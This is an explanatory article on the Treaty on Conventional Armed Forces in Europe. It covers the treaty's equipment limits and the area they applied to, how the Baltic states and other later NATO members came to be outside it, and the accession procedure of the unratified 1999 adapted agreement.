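# The Baltic States and Other NATO Members Outside the CFE Treaty

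## The CFE Treaty and the territory it counted

The 16 members of NATO and six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited the heavy non-nuclear weapons that the two sides could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The limits applied only on the territory of the treaty's parties. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania never joined the treaty, so when they entered NATO in 2004, the alliance gained land on Russia's border where the limits did not apply. Russia objected to this for years and withdrew from the treaty in 2023.

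### What the 1990 treaty limited

The two alliances began talks on troop cuts in Central Europe in 1973 but never reached a final agreement. New negotiations opened in Vienna in March 1989 to address a more specific worry, recorded in the treaty's preamble, about the ability to launch a surprise attack or a large-scale offensive. Such attacks require massed armour, artillery and aircraft, so the negotiators limited those. They left troop numbers to a separate 1992 agreement, which was politically but not legally binding.

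The limits covered five categories of weapon, known together as treaty-limited equipment. The definitions are exact. A battle tank, for instance, is a tracked armoured vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn full circle. Artillery starts at a calibre of 100 millimetres. Armoured combat vehicles include troop carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and lighter vehicles with a heavy gun. The main numbers, from the official British print of the text, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), are these:

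| Category | Each group of states | Of which in active units | Any one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,500 |

States had to keep ground equipment above the active-unit figures in fenced storage sites and, except for small numbers out for repair, could remove it only after giving 42 days' notice. The last column gives the limit for any single country, about a third of the European total. Only the Soviet Union, with an entitlement of 13,150 tanks, came near that limit.

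The two "groups of states parties" were the Western and Eastern alliances as they stood in 1990, and Article II lists their members by name. A country that changed alliance stayed in its original group, so Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic formally remained in the Eastern group after joining NATO. The drafters had foreseen such moves but provided only for a special conference to discuss them. The members of each group divided its total and notified all the other parties. Once a group had allotted its full total, one member could raise its share only if another lowered its own.

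Equal totals alone would have let either side mass its whole allowance in one place, so the treaty also set lower limits for ground equipment in a series of nested zones. In the smallest zone, which covered Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Benelux countries, each group could have up to 7,500 tanks in active units. The northern and southern edges of the treaty area formed the flank zone, with a limit of 4,700 tanks per group. Its northern part consisted of Norway, Iceland and the Soviet Union's Leningrad Military District. Aircraft and helicopters had no zonal limits. *Article III*, an analysis by US officials for the Senate that is hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that aircraft move too easily for such limits to be practical or verifiable.

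States over their limits had 40 months to reduce their holdings, with a quarter of the cuts due after 16 months and 60 per cent after 28. The parties' combined holdings fell from 201,005 items in November 1990 to 130,813 five years later, according to Lachowski (2002), *The Adapted CFE Treaty and the Admission of the Baltic States*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

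The parties verified compliance through data exchange and inspection. Every December, each party gave the others a list of its units, with each unit's weapons and its map coordinates to within about 300 metres. Other parties could then send inspectors at 36 hours' notice, and the inspectors named the site they wanted to see only after arriving. Once the cuts were complete, each state had to accept inspections covering 15 per cent of its listed units and depots every year. There were also challenge inspections of unlisted areas. The parties took disputes to the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna, which included all of them and acted only by consensus.

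### Where a weapon counted

Under Article III, every weapon in the five categories counts if it is within the "area of application", which Article II defines as the parties' land territory in Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. The article makes seven exceptions, including weapons still in the factory, museum pieces, equipment awaiting export, and equipment that crosses the area in no more than seven days while in transit between two places outside it.

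The rule depends on where a weapon is located and hardly at all on which part of the armed forces holds it. Almost immediately, the Soviet Union claimed that tanks and guns belonging to its naval infantry and coastal defence units did not count. The other 21 signatories disagreed, and the dispute delayed ratification for months. It ended in June 1991, when Moscow committed to keeping those weapons within its limits and making extra cuts of 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. In the US analysis hosted by FAS, officials put the burden of proof on any state that wanted to exclude a weapon.

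Equipment outside the area did not count toward the treaty's limits, whether it was an American tank in Texas, a Soviet tank in Siberia, or a party's tank in a European country that had not joined. The last case mattered little in 1990, because the European states outside the two alliances, such as Sweden, Finland and Switzerland, did not host NATO or Soviet armies. The Baltic republics were then inside the area as part of the Soviet Union's Baltic Military District. The parties removed them from it in October 1991, after they had regained independence.

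If a German tank is based in Germany, for example, Germany reports it each December, and it counts towards Germany's own maximum, the Western group's limit of 20,000 tanks and the central zone's limit of 7,500.

Germany now sends the tank to Poland, with Poland's consent. The tank still belongs to Germany, so it stays in the German figure and in the Western total, even though Poland is in the Eastern group. Poland, like Germany, is in the central zone, so the zonal figure doesn't change either. Germany has to report the new location, and Russia may inspect the tank there.

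Then the tank goes on by rail to Lithuania. When it crosses the border it leaves the area of application, so Germany's count and the Western group's count each fall by one, although the tank itself is unchanged. The treaty gives inspectors no right to follow it. If the Western group had been exactly at its limit of 20,000, it could now bring in another tank from a factory or from North America, and there would be 20,001 Western tanks on the continent. An American tank bound for Lithuania would not have had to be counted on the way either, because the transit exception covered it if it landed at a Polish port and crossed the border within seven days.

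The spare place under the ceilings made little difference, since the parties were already well below their limits. According to Lachowski's figures, by January 2002 their combined holdings were about 29,000 items below the ceilings they had agreed in 1999. But once tanks crossed the border into Lithuania, the treaty neither limited their number nor gave a right to inspect them.

None of the treaty's 23 articles forbids a party to send its weapons to a country outside the treaty, and the exception for exports implies that some weapons will leave. Four provisions deal with closely related matters but don't prevent such a move.

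- Article VIII required states to reach their limits by destroying equipment, converting it, or disposing of it in a few other listed ways. A state with too many tanks in 1992 could not meet its obligation by parking the surplus abroad. Once a state had made its cuts, though, the article did not stop later departures.
- The protocol on information exchange obliged each party to report every year what had left the area in the previous 12 months and stayed out, with the last reported location inside it. It did not have to give the destination. For the tank in the example, the other parties would have learned that it was last in Poland.
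- Article XVI gave the Joint Consultative Group the task of dealing with "possible circumvention". The article does not define the term, and because the group worked by consensus, the state under complaint could block any finding.
- Article XIX gave each party a right to withdraw if another party built up weapons beyond the reach of the limits until they were "an obvious threat to the balance of forces" inside the area.

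The last of these shows that the drafters knew uncounted weapons might one day upset the balance, and their remedy was to let a state leave the treaty. Under the clause's wording, a large build-up in Lithuania could have justified withdrawal, but one tank or one battalion plainly could not. When Russia withdrew, its notice followed the wording of the general withdrawal clause, which covers extraordinary events that jeopardise a state's supreme interests, rather than the wording of this narrower clause.

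### The adapted agreement of 1999

By the mid-1990s, the treaty's two groups of states no longer matched the actual alliances. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, eight Soviet successor states had taken over the Soviet Union's place in the treaty, and Czechoslovakia had split in two, which brought the number of parties to 30. On 19 November 1999, all 30 signed the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* in Istanbul, published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It replaced the group totals with two kinds of limit for individual countries.

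A national ceiling limited how much equipment a state could own in the area of application, in each of the five categories. A territorial ceiling limited the total ground equipment, domestic and foreign, on a state's territory. Germany had a national ceiling of 3,444 tanks and a territorial ceiling of 4,704. If Germany had kept its full 3,444 at home, its allies could have stationed another 1,260 there, or more if Germany had kept fewer. An American tank in Bavaria would have counted against both the 1,812 tanks that the United States could own in the area and Germany's territorial ceiling. A state could raise either ceiling only if another state lowered its own by the same amount, and increases above a set size needed the consent of all parties.

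The result for the German tank is much the same under these rules. In Poland it would have counted against Germany's national ceiling and Poland's territorial ceiling. In Lithuania it would have counted against neither kind of ceiling, because the new text still confined the area of application to the parties' own territory. One clause allowed equipment in the area to be transferred only to other parties, but it covered transfers to a new owner inside the area and did not stop a state from moving its own tank out. The main change for countries like Lithuania was that the adapted agreement, unlike the 1990 treaty, let new states join and take on ceilings of their own.

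The agreement never entered into force because it needed ratification by all 30 signatories. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that tracks arms control treaties, only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia completed the process. Ukraine ratified the agreement but did not deposit the documents with the Netherlands, which keeps the treaty's official records. The NATO members would not ratify until Russia met its Istanbul commitments, which were promises made in 1999 to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. The 1990 treaty had also needed every signatory to ratify, and it came into force ten days after Belarus and Kazakhstan deposited the last two ratifications. Under the same rule in the 1999 agreement, any one of the 30 signatories could block the changes and keep the old treaty, which divided its members into two groups and had no way for new states to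 join.

### Timeline

The dates of entry into force, withdrawal and the first allied suspensions come from *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The dates for 2007 to 2015 come from NTI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 1990 | Twenty-two states sign the CFE Treaty in Paris |
| 18 October 1991 | The parties acknowledge that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are outside the area of application |
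| 9 November 1992 | The treaty enters into force, after provisional application from 17 July |
| End of 1995 | The parties have largely completed their cuts |
| 31 May 1996 | The parties loosen the flank limits for Russia and Ukraine |
| 19 November 1999 | All 30 parties sign the adapted agreement in Istanbul |
| 2004 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania join NATO |
| 14 July 2007 | Russia announces that it will suspend the treaty; in December it stops sharing data and accepting inspections |
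| 22 November 2011 | The United States announces that it and its NATO allies will stop carrying out certain obligations towards Russia |
| 10 March 2015 | Russia announces that it is leaving the Joint Consultative Group |
| 9 June 2023 | Russia gives notice of withdrawal |
| 7 November 2023 | Russia's withdrawal takes effect; the United States and several allies give notice that they are suspending the treaty |
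| 2024–2025 | Most of the other parties suspend it, including Poland and Turkey in 2024 and Ukraine in 2025 |
| 2026 | The treaty still exists in law, but almost all of its 29 remaining parties have suspended it |

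## How the Baltic states and later NATO members came to be outside

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were inside the treaty's area in November 1990 only because the Soviet Union still held them. Moscow recognised their independence in September 1991, when the treaty was still unratified. The signatories then had to decide whether the three states would take part and how to count the Soviet tanks and guns still in Baltic garrisons.

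### The statement of 18 October 1991

None of the three Baltic governments wanted to join the treaty. They regarded the Soviet forces on their territory as an occupying army and wanted them to leave as soon as possible. According to Lachowski, they feared that taking part would legitimise a prolonged Soviet military presence and Soviet influence. They had some grounds for this fear, because the treaty treats stationing troops abroad as an ordinary arrangement between two parties, in which the receiving state becomes a host with its own duties. If Latvia had joined in 1991, it would have formally become the host of the Soviet forces on its territory.

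The Baltic governments still wanted the Soviet weapons to count against Soviet limits and, if possible, to be among those that Moscow had to destroy. But once Baltic territory left the area of application, the weapons there would have stopped counting toward the Soviet total. Moscow would have had to destroy fewer weapons and could have kept more in the neighbouring Baltic states.

American diplomats in Moscow informally suggested a way round this, and the Joint Consultative Group met in extraordinary session in Vienna on 18 October 1991. The chairman read out statements, which the delegates accepted without comment. Their full English text is in the US Senate Armed Services Committee's *Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (1991), the record of two hearings held the following month.

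In the first part, the parties acknowledged that, "in view of the sovereignty" of the three states, the area of application did not include their territories. The Soviet Union then committed itself to apply every provision of the treaty to all its equipment that had been there on or after 19 November 1990, the day of signature. It would report those weapons as its own holdings and count them towards the number it had to cut. This covered weapons that had already left the Baltic republics as well as any that arrived later. The other 21 signatories made matching statements.

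Inspection was harder to arrange, because the parties could not impose duties on states outside the treaty. They acknowledged that any inspection on Baltic soil would require the "consent and cooperation" of the state concerned. Sam Nunn, the committee's chairman, told the first hearing that the forces would remain open to inspection until they left, which was more than the text guaranteed. The State Department wrote more cautiously to the committee that Baltic leaders had indicated that they were willing to allow inspections, but that nobody could yet predict whether they would accept all the duties of a host.

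The statement dealt only with Soviet weapons, and its last paragraph said that the agreement would not be a precedent. Nobody seems to have considered that Western weapons might one day arrive in the Baltic states. Nunn and the committee's senior Republican, John Warner, had sent the State Department eight questions about Baltic independence, all of which concerned Soviet equipment or the legal form of an agreement to cover it. This is unsurprising, because in October 1991 Soviet troops were still in the Baltic capitals and NATO had not admitted any former member of the Warsaw Pact.

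In the same answers, American officials judged whether a new state could safely stay out of the treaty by how much heavy equipment it owned. They wrote that an independent Ukraine that kept large amounts would "almost certainly" have to join, and that if a "militarily-significant" new state refused the limits, the United States might even have legal grounds to leave the treaty. They did not apply this reasoning to the Baltic states, which had almost no heavy weapons of their own. Their test also did not account for foreign forces that a new state might later invite in.

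Governments also had a practical reason to keep the fix small. The treaty was before parliaments in most of the 22 capitals, and the State Department warned that reopening any part of it could cause the whole treaty to fail. The German foreign minister sent the statement to parliament on 25 October. The accompanying note, printed in the Bundestag's *Unterrichtung durch die Bundesregierung* (1991), described the statement as a clarification of Soviet obligations that changed none of them and so needed no parliamentary approval.

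In principle, the Baltic states could still join the treaty. Mark Lennox-Boyd, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament on 19 December 1991 that it was for them to decide whether to accede (Hansard, 1991). But the 1990 treaty had no accession clause, and the eight other Soviet republics joined only as successors to the Soviet Union. That route suited Ukraine and Belarus but would have been awkward for the Baltic states, whose legal position was that the Soviet Union had occupied them illegally since 1940.

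### How Soviet weapons counted until they left

The Soviet Union ceased to exist ten weeks after the Vienna statement, so a successor state had to take on its promise. The eight successor states divided the Soviet entitlements at Tashkent on 15 May 1992, in the *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992). Under Article 1, Russia took on the treaty's rights and obligations for the forces still in Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia and due to return to Russia, along with those in Poland and Germany. If a unit went to another successor state instead, that state would take over the obligations.

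A Russian tank at a base in Latvia in 1993 therefore counted towards the 6,400 tanks that Russia could have in the area of application, even though Latvia was outside it. The Soviet statement was to last as long as the treaty. Under its wording, a Russian tank that returned to Latvia in 2005 would also have counted against Russia's limits, although an American tank there would not have counted against American limits.

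The withdrawal was slow. Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Russian Foreign and Security Policy*, a doctoral dissertation that draws heavily on Russian sources, describes the negotiations. President Boris Yeltsin placed the forces under Russian jurisdiction in January 1992. In May his defence minister, Pavel Grachev, said that only 40 per cent would leave by 1994 and the rest later, once Russia had finished bringing its troops home from Germany and Poland. In September Russia and Lithuania agreed on a complete withdrawal by 31 August 1993. The next month Yeltsin suspended withdrawals from all three countries until they had signed formal agreements and guaranteed the welfare of Russian soldiers and their families.

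That autumn, Vladimir Shumeyko, Russia's first deputy prime minister, said that a Russian withdrawal from the Baltic states would alter the balance of power between military alliances, and that NATO countries should withdraw forces from other regions in return. He was treating the Baltic states as part of the balance with NATO more than a decade before they joined the alliance. More than two years after independence, the Baltic Assembly, which brings together members of the three parliaments, complained that Russian troops had left Lithuania but were still in Estonia and Latvia. The remaining troops left in August 1994.

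The Baltic refusal to join had not, as far as the record shows, delayed any of this, and it had not left Soviet weapons uncounted. Staying out worked well as a way of dealing with the occupation, though its disadvantages appeared later.

### The Pskov decision of 1996

After Russian troops left, the Baltic states benefited considerably from the CFE Treaty without belonging to it. Its flank limits restricted how many tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces Russia could keep in the Leningrad Military District, which borders Estonia and Latvia. The Baltic states accepted no ceilings, reported nothing under the treaty and received no inspectors, but they also had no vote when the parties changed the limits.

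Russia had wanted looser flank limits since 1993, chiefly because of fighting in the Caucasus, and it missed the November 1995 deadline for meeting the existing ones. At their first review conference, held in Vienna from 15 to 31 May 1996, the parties agreed to the Flank Document, which gave Russia three more years to comply and redrew the zone so that it covered less of Russia. The regions they removed included Pskov oblast, which borders Estonia and Latvia. Equipment in Pskov would no longer count toward Russia's flank limits.

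Pskov got its own limit of 600 armoured combat vehicles. Lachowski puts the previous limit at 180, so the permitted number more than tripled. Raising the limit did not in itself send any vehicles to Pskov, but the old limit had been the neighbouring governments' only legally binding protection.

They objected to how the change was made as much as to the number. On 3 June, a senior Estonian foreign ministry official said the change damaged the security interests of Estonia and Latvia, according to *Estonia Concerned Over CFE Treaty Changes* (1996), a news brief from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. The official said the United States had assured Estonia that the new figure would be no higher than 300, and found it "disappointing" that nobody had consulted the countries concerned. The official's statement is the only evidence given here for that assurance. The brief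 gives both the old and new figures as tanks, but Lachowski's more reliable breakdown of the Russian allowances applies the limit of 600 to armoured combat vehicles.

The Latvian foreign minister, Valdis Birkavs, was blunter but more forgiving. He said the same day, in remarks Lachowski quotes from the *Baltic Times*, that the Baltic states were "to some extent sacrificed for the benefit of general interest". But he thought the real issue was whether the treaty would survive. He called it very fragile and said Latvia would be worse off if the parties did not extend it.

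Birkavs's second point makes it harder to say how much membership would have helped the Baltic states. Under the consensus rule, any one of them could have blocked the Flank Document, but a government that feared the treaty's collapse more than the concession would probably not have used its veto. It might have bargained for the lower figure of 300, or for a promise that Russia would not fill the new allowance. Either would have been more than the Baltic states got. Three weeks later, when the parties had already adopted the document, the Baltic presidents were discussing the amendments in New York with Robert Dole, the Republican candidate for the US presidency, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Dole Indicates Support for Balts* (1996).

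The episode changed Baltic policy. When negotiations on the adapted agreement began in 1997, the three states followed them closely and worked through friendly governments to make sure they could join the new agreement. Lachowski describes Estonia and Lithuania as particularly active and Latvia as less decided. The three states also suspected that joining an arms control treaty too soon might harm their chances of entering NATO.

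Meanwhile, the Baltic states obtained some of the treaty's benefits by other means. All three took part in the Vienna Document, a politically binding set of measures under which the OSCE states exchange military data and accept a small number of visits. Lithuania also gained some insight into military activity in Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave on its south-western border, through an exchange of diplomatic notes with Russia. These arrangements provided information about Russian forces but did not limit them.

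### Which new NATO members were parties

Sixteen states have joined NATO since the CFE Treaty was signed, and only six of them were parties to it. The difference reflects alliance membership in 1990. Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania signed as members of the Warsaw Pact, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia later took Czechoslovakia's place. The other ten belonged to neither group of states parties. Slovenia, Croatia, Montenegro and North Macedonia were then republics of Yugoslavia, which was in neither alliance. Albania had left the Warsaw Pact in 1968. Finland and Sweden were neutral, and the Baltic states ceased to be part of the treaty's area of application when they regained independence.

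| State | Joined NATO | CFE status |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland | 12 March 1999 | Parties, Eastern group |
| Bulgaria, Romania, Slovakia | 29 March 2004 | Parties, Eastern group |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 29 March 2004 | Not parties; outside the area since October 1991 |
| Slovenia | 29 March 2004 | Not a party |
| Albania | 1 April 2009 | Not a party |
| Croatia | 1 April 2009 | Not a party; bound by the Florence Agreement |
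| Montenegro | 5 June 2017 | Not a party; bound by the Florence Agreement |
| North Macedonia | 27 March 2020 | Not a party |
| Finland | 4 April 2023 | Not a party |
| Sweden | 7 March 2024 | Not a party |

The six parties remained in the treaty when they joined NATO, but Russia disputed which group's total they should count toward. The other ten were outside the treaty, so when they joined, NATO gained territory that the treaty did not cover.

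Some of that territory mattered more to Moscow than the rest. Of the ten states, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Lithuania (through Kaliningrad) border Russia. The others are in the Balkans or on the far side of the Baltic Sea. In 2002, when Slovenia was about to join NATO, Lachowski thought Russia was unlikely to make difficulties if Slovenia joined the treaty too, simply because the country was so far away.

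### The Florence Agreement

Croatia and Montenegro were outside the CFE Treaty, but the Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control, usually called the Florence Agreement, limited their heavy weapons. It grew out of the peace settlement that ended the war in Bosnia. Croatia, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (then Serbia and Montenegro), Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the two entities into which the settlement had divided Bosnia signed it in 1996. The agreement followed the CFE Treaty's approach, capping each side's weapons in the same five categories. Montenegro joined separately after becoming independent in 2006.

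The Florence Agreement was meant to stop the former enemies from rearming against one another, and it limited the weapons they themselves owned, not those their allies might bring in. The United States and Germany were not parties, so an American or German tank stationed in Croatia would not have counted toward Croatia's limit. Russia was not a party either and had no right under the agreement to send inspectors there.

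No treaty limited how many tanks Slovenia, Albania and North Macedonia could own, though they too exchanged data under the Vienna Document. Slovenia had been part of Yugoslavia but stayed out of the agreement, and Lachowski described Albania and North Macedonia as being in a "no-arms-control limbo".

### Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden had their own reason for staying out, which concerned secrecy more than numbers. Both planned to defend their territory by calling up reservists in a crisis and equipping them from many small, scattered weapon stores, whose locations had to stay secret. The CFE Treaty's yearly data exchange would have revealed those locations. Countries with large standing armies in well-known barracks gave away little by reporting them, but Finland would have shown Russia which sites to attack first.

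The issue came up in the early 1990s, when European governments discussed merging the CFE commitments with the milder confidence-building measures that already applied to the whole continent. The neutral states held back because, according to Lachowski, they thought such openness was too risky while relations between Russia and the West, and among the former Soviet republics, were so uncertain. They preferred to develop the milder measures step by step.

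Finland also worried about cost, since it would have had to reorganise its mobilisation system to fit the treaty's verification rules. The government still approved of the treaty's limits on Russian forces in the north-west and wanted the adapted agreement to enter into force. In 2000 it reached a separate arrangement with Russia that gave each country one additional evaluation visit a year, with Finland's to take place in the Leningrad Military District. Finland could accept this modest form of inspection without opening all its stores. Lachowski described the neutral states at this time, a little unkindly but accurately, as receiving security from the treaty but hesitating to provide any.

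Sweden had less to protect than Finland. By 2002 it was already concentrating its equipment at fewer sites, which weakened the secrecy argument. Lachowski also found it less bound by Cold War habits in arms control. Sweden's reluctance was partly political, since officials had long seen the treaty as a bargain between two blocs and Sweden belonged to neither, although that view was softening. The government had not announced a position on the adapted agreement.

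Lachowski expected Finland and Sweden to come under pressure to join the adapted agreement once the Baltic states had done so. The agreement never entered into force, so no country could join it. Finland and Sweden were still outside the treaty when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led them to apply for NATO membership. Finland joined the alliance about two months before Russia gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, and Sweden joined four months after Russia had left.

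## How a state could join under the 1999 adapted agreement

The ten countries that entered NATO from outside the CFE Treaty had no way to join the treaty, because the 1990 text contained no procedure for new members. The adapted agreement of 1999 added one in Article XVIII. Almost any country in Europe could have applied, but any existing party could have vetoed the application, and no country could apply until all 30 signatories had ratified the agreement.

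### Why the 1990 treaty had no accession clause

Lachowski attributes the omission to the treaty's design as a bargain between two blocs. The preamble describes the signatories as parties to the Western or Warsaw alliance treaties, and the main limits apply to each group's total. A new member would have needed a place in one of the groups.

Sweden, for example, belonged to neither alliance in 1991. If the parties had put it in the Western group, NATO's members would have had to share their limit of 20,000 tanks with a neutral country. If they had put it in neither group, Sweden would have faced only the single-state limit of 13,300 tanks, which was too high to constrain a country of its size.

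In the 1990 treaty, as officially printed by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, Article XVIII committed the parties to further negotiations, including on troop numbers. They were to try to finish these negotiations by a meeting in Helsinki in 1992. The article had served its purpose once they reached their agreement on troops, and in 1999 the drafters replaced it with the accession procedure.

The parties could still have admitted a new state by amending the 1990 treaty. Any party could propose an amendment, and the Netherlands, as depositary, would circulate it. If three parties asked for a conference, it had to open within 21 days. All 30 parties then had to approve and ratify the amendment, which would enter into force ten days after the last ratification reached the Netherlands. An amendment to admit Estonia would have had to add the country to one of the two lists in Article II, assign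 its territory to one of the nested zones, and fit its weapons within a group total that the existing members had already divided among themselves. Admitting a second state would have required another 30 ratifications unless the same amendment admitted both.

Without an amendment, the treaty could gain parties only when existing ones broke up, as Dunay points out in *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not*, a chapter in the OSCE Yearbook for 2003.

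According to an OSCE summary, the 1999 agreement opened the treaty to new states and ended its division into two blocs. The second change made the first much easier, because once each country had its own ceilings, a new state needed only ceilings of its own and did not have to be assigned to a bloc.

### The steps in Article XVIII

The text of the agreement, as published by the OSCE, sets out this procedure:

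1. The applicant sends a written request to the Netherlands. Any OSCE state may apply if its land territory lies in Europe between the Atlantic and the Urals.
2. In the request, the applicant lists its types of equipment and proposes its own national and territorial ceilings. It may change these figures later.
3. The Netherlands notifies all the parties, and any of them may ask for more information.
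4. No later than 21 days after that notification, the parties start meeting in the Joint Consultative Group to negotiate the terms. They may invite the applicant to attend.
5. The parties consider each request individually and "in an expeditious manner", and they decide by consensus.
6. They write the terms into an Agreement on Accession between themselves and the applicant.
7. Every party confirms to the Netherlands that it approves the Agreement on Accession.
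8. The applicant ratifies under its own constitution and deposits an instrument of accession, in which it acknowledges the terms.
9. The treaty enters into force for the applicant ten days later.

Dunay says 25 states could have applied, but this is the number of all OSCE members outside the treaty. Four of them (Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) lie wholly in Central Asia and would have failed the geographical test. That leaves at most 21, including Andorra, Monaco and the Holy See.

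Under the 1999 agreement, as under the 1990 treaty, consensus in the Joint Consultative Group meant that no party's representative objected. A party did not have to justify an objection. Even after allowing the talks to succeed, it could stop the application by withholding its approval of the finished agreement.

The procedure also favoured the existing parties in smaller ways. An applicant had no right to attend the talks in which others negotiated its ceilings. These talks had to start within 21 days, but there was no deadline for finishing them. Because the parties had to take each request separately, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could have applied on the same day and still received different answers. For example, Russia could have agreed terms with Lithuania while holding out for stricter ones from Estonia.

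Even so, joining under Article XVIII was less demanding than the old route by amendment. Only the applicant had to ratify. The existing parties had to confirm their approval, but the article set no procedure for doing so, so a government could have approved without a parliamentary vote if its constitution allowed it.

### What the Agreement on Accession had to settle

The most important matter was the ceilings, for which the 1999 text gives no formula. The original 30 parties had negotiated theirs, starting from what they already held or were entitled to hold. In 2002 Estonia and Lithuania had no tanks and Latvia had three, so their holdings would have been a poor guide.

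Two other articles explicitly left details to the Agreement on Accession. Under Article VIII, on the destruction of surplus weapons, that agreement would specify any cuts the new member must make and how long it has to make them. This would have mattered for a heavily armed applicant such as Finland, but hardly at all for the Baltic states.

The other gap was in Article XII, which covers armoured infantry fighting vehicles held by internal security forces, such as border guards and interior ministry troops. A state could leave a certain number of these vehicles out of its ceilings. For existing parties, that number was the greatest of 100 vehicles, 5 per cent of the national ceiling for armoured combat vehicles, and the number those forces held in November 1990. For a new member, the Agreement on Accession would have set it. If the new member's national ceiling was 250 armoured combat vehicles,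 5 per cent would have been only 12. A wary neighbour would have wanted a limit below the standard minimum of 100, which would have allowed 100 uncounted vehicles on top of the 250.

In return for accepting limits, a new member would have gained rights that the Baltic states had lacked since 1991. It would have received annual data on Russian forces, could have sent inspectors to verify the data, and would have had a vote in a body that decides by consensus. Estonia and Latvia had reason to value that vote, because the parties had loosened the limits on Pskov in 1996 without consulting them.

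### Two locks

Two obstacles kept the Baltic states from joining. The first was Article 31, which required all 30 signatories to ratify the agreement before it could enter into force. Until they did, Article XVIII did not apply and the Netherlands had no request to circulate. Dunay quotes Harri Tiido, an Estonian foreign ministry official, who said in July 2002 that before the agreement entered into force "there is no way to join it".

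Any signatory could stop new states from joining by not ratifying the agreement, even for reasons unrelated to the Baltic region. The NATO members were waiting for Russia to meet its Istanbul commitments before ratifying, and Georgia had told the other parties in 2001 that its parliament would not ratify until Russia did so.

The second obstacle was the veto over each application. An applicant had no control over the first obstacle, but it could reduce the risk of a veto by offering lower ceilings or accepting extra conditions. The Baltic states never reached that stage. Dunay describes the result as a strange asymmetry, in which Russia asked the Baltic states to join and their governments could only reply that the request was premature.

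### Would Russia have used its veto?

Dunay doubted that any party would refuse an applicant outright. A state left outside the treaty can build up its forces without limits, so the more a party worries about a state's military strength, the more it should want that state to join. Dunay expected the Joint Consultative Group to argue about the applicant's ceilings, with little dispute over whether to admit it.

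Dunay drew a contrast with the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Its members also decide on applications by consensus, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. Turkey, which does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, used this rule to keep Cyprus out. The quarrel was long, and *Open Skies in turbulence* (2023) describes the treatment of the Cypriot application as a crisis. Dunay argued that Turkey ran no particular risk by blocking Cyprus. Turkey gave up the chance to fly over the island, but keeping Cyprus out did not free it to do anything that membership would have forbidden.

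Estonia's accession to the Open Skies Treaty is a closer parallel to the Baltic case. The Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992* dates it to March 2005, a year after Estonia joined NATO. Russia was a member of the treaty by then and let Estonia in, even though a veto would have had little consequence for Russia. Turkey objected to Cyprus over whether it was a legitimate state, but Russia had recognised all three Baltic states in 1991. This supports Dunay's view that Russia would not have kept them out permanently.

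Russia could still have delayed its consent to get better terms, and Dunay's argument is much weaker against this. Lachowski thought that Russia would "undoubtedly" try to impose conditions on the Baltic states, using its ratification as leverage, because they could not join until every signatory, including Russia, had ratified the adapted agreement. Russia later ratified it and gave up that leverage, but it would have kept its veto in the Joint Consultative Group.

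On the Baltic question alone, the veto would have given Russia a fairly weak bargaining position. Blocking Estonia would have left the country as it was, in NATO and free of limits. The Estonian government could have lived with that for a long time, while Russia had been asking for years for the gap to be closed. Russia's position would have been stronger if NATO governments had badly wanted the Baltic states in the treaty for the sake of good relations with Moscow, because they could then have pressed the three to accept Russian terms. Lachowski expected some pressure of this kind from NATO.

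Russia may also have had a reason to be patient that Dunay does not consider. Lachowski expected the Baltic ceilings to be well above what the three states owned, and assumed that their allies would then supply weapons to reach those ceilings. The Baltic states might therefore have had more tanks after joining the treaty, at least at first. Russia would have gained a guaranteed maximum and the right to inspect. If Russian planners thought that the three countries would stay almost unarmed anyway, they risked little by holding out for a lower maximum.

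Belarus, which borders Latvia and Lithuania, had a veto, as did Russia. Lachowski thought the policies of its president, Alexander Lukashenko, were too erratic to predict, though Moscow would probably have tried to get Belarus to adopt Russia's position.

### A worked example with proposed Baltic ceilings

Lachowski reprints possible ceilings from *Baltic CFE Membership*, a 2001 study by K. Bolving for the Danish Institute of International Affairs. Bolving based them on military sufficiency, meaning enough equipment for each country to defend itself. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the national ceiling, then the territorial ceiling. The last two rows add the largest temporary deployments that the adapted agreement would have allowed if all three states had received them at once.

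| | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 150 / 200 | 200 / 250 | 325 / 400 |
| Latvia | 150 / 200 | 200 / 250 | 325 / 400 |
| Lithuania | 200 / 250 | 250 / 300 | 400 / 500 |
| All three | 500 / 650 | 650 / 800 | 1,050 / 1,300 |
| Territorial total with a basic deployment in each | 1,109 | 1,523 | 1,720 |
| Territorial total with an exceptional deployment in each | 2,027 | 2,969 | 2,560 |

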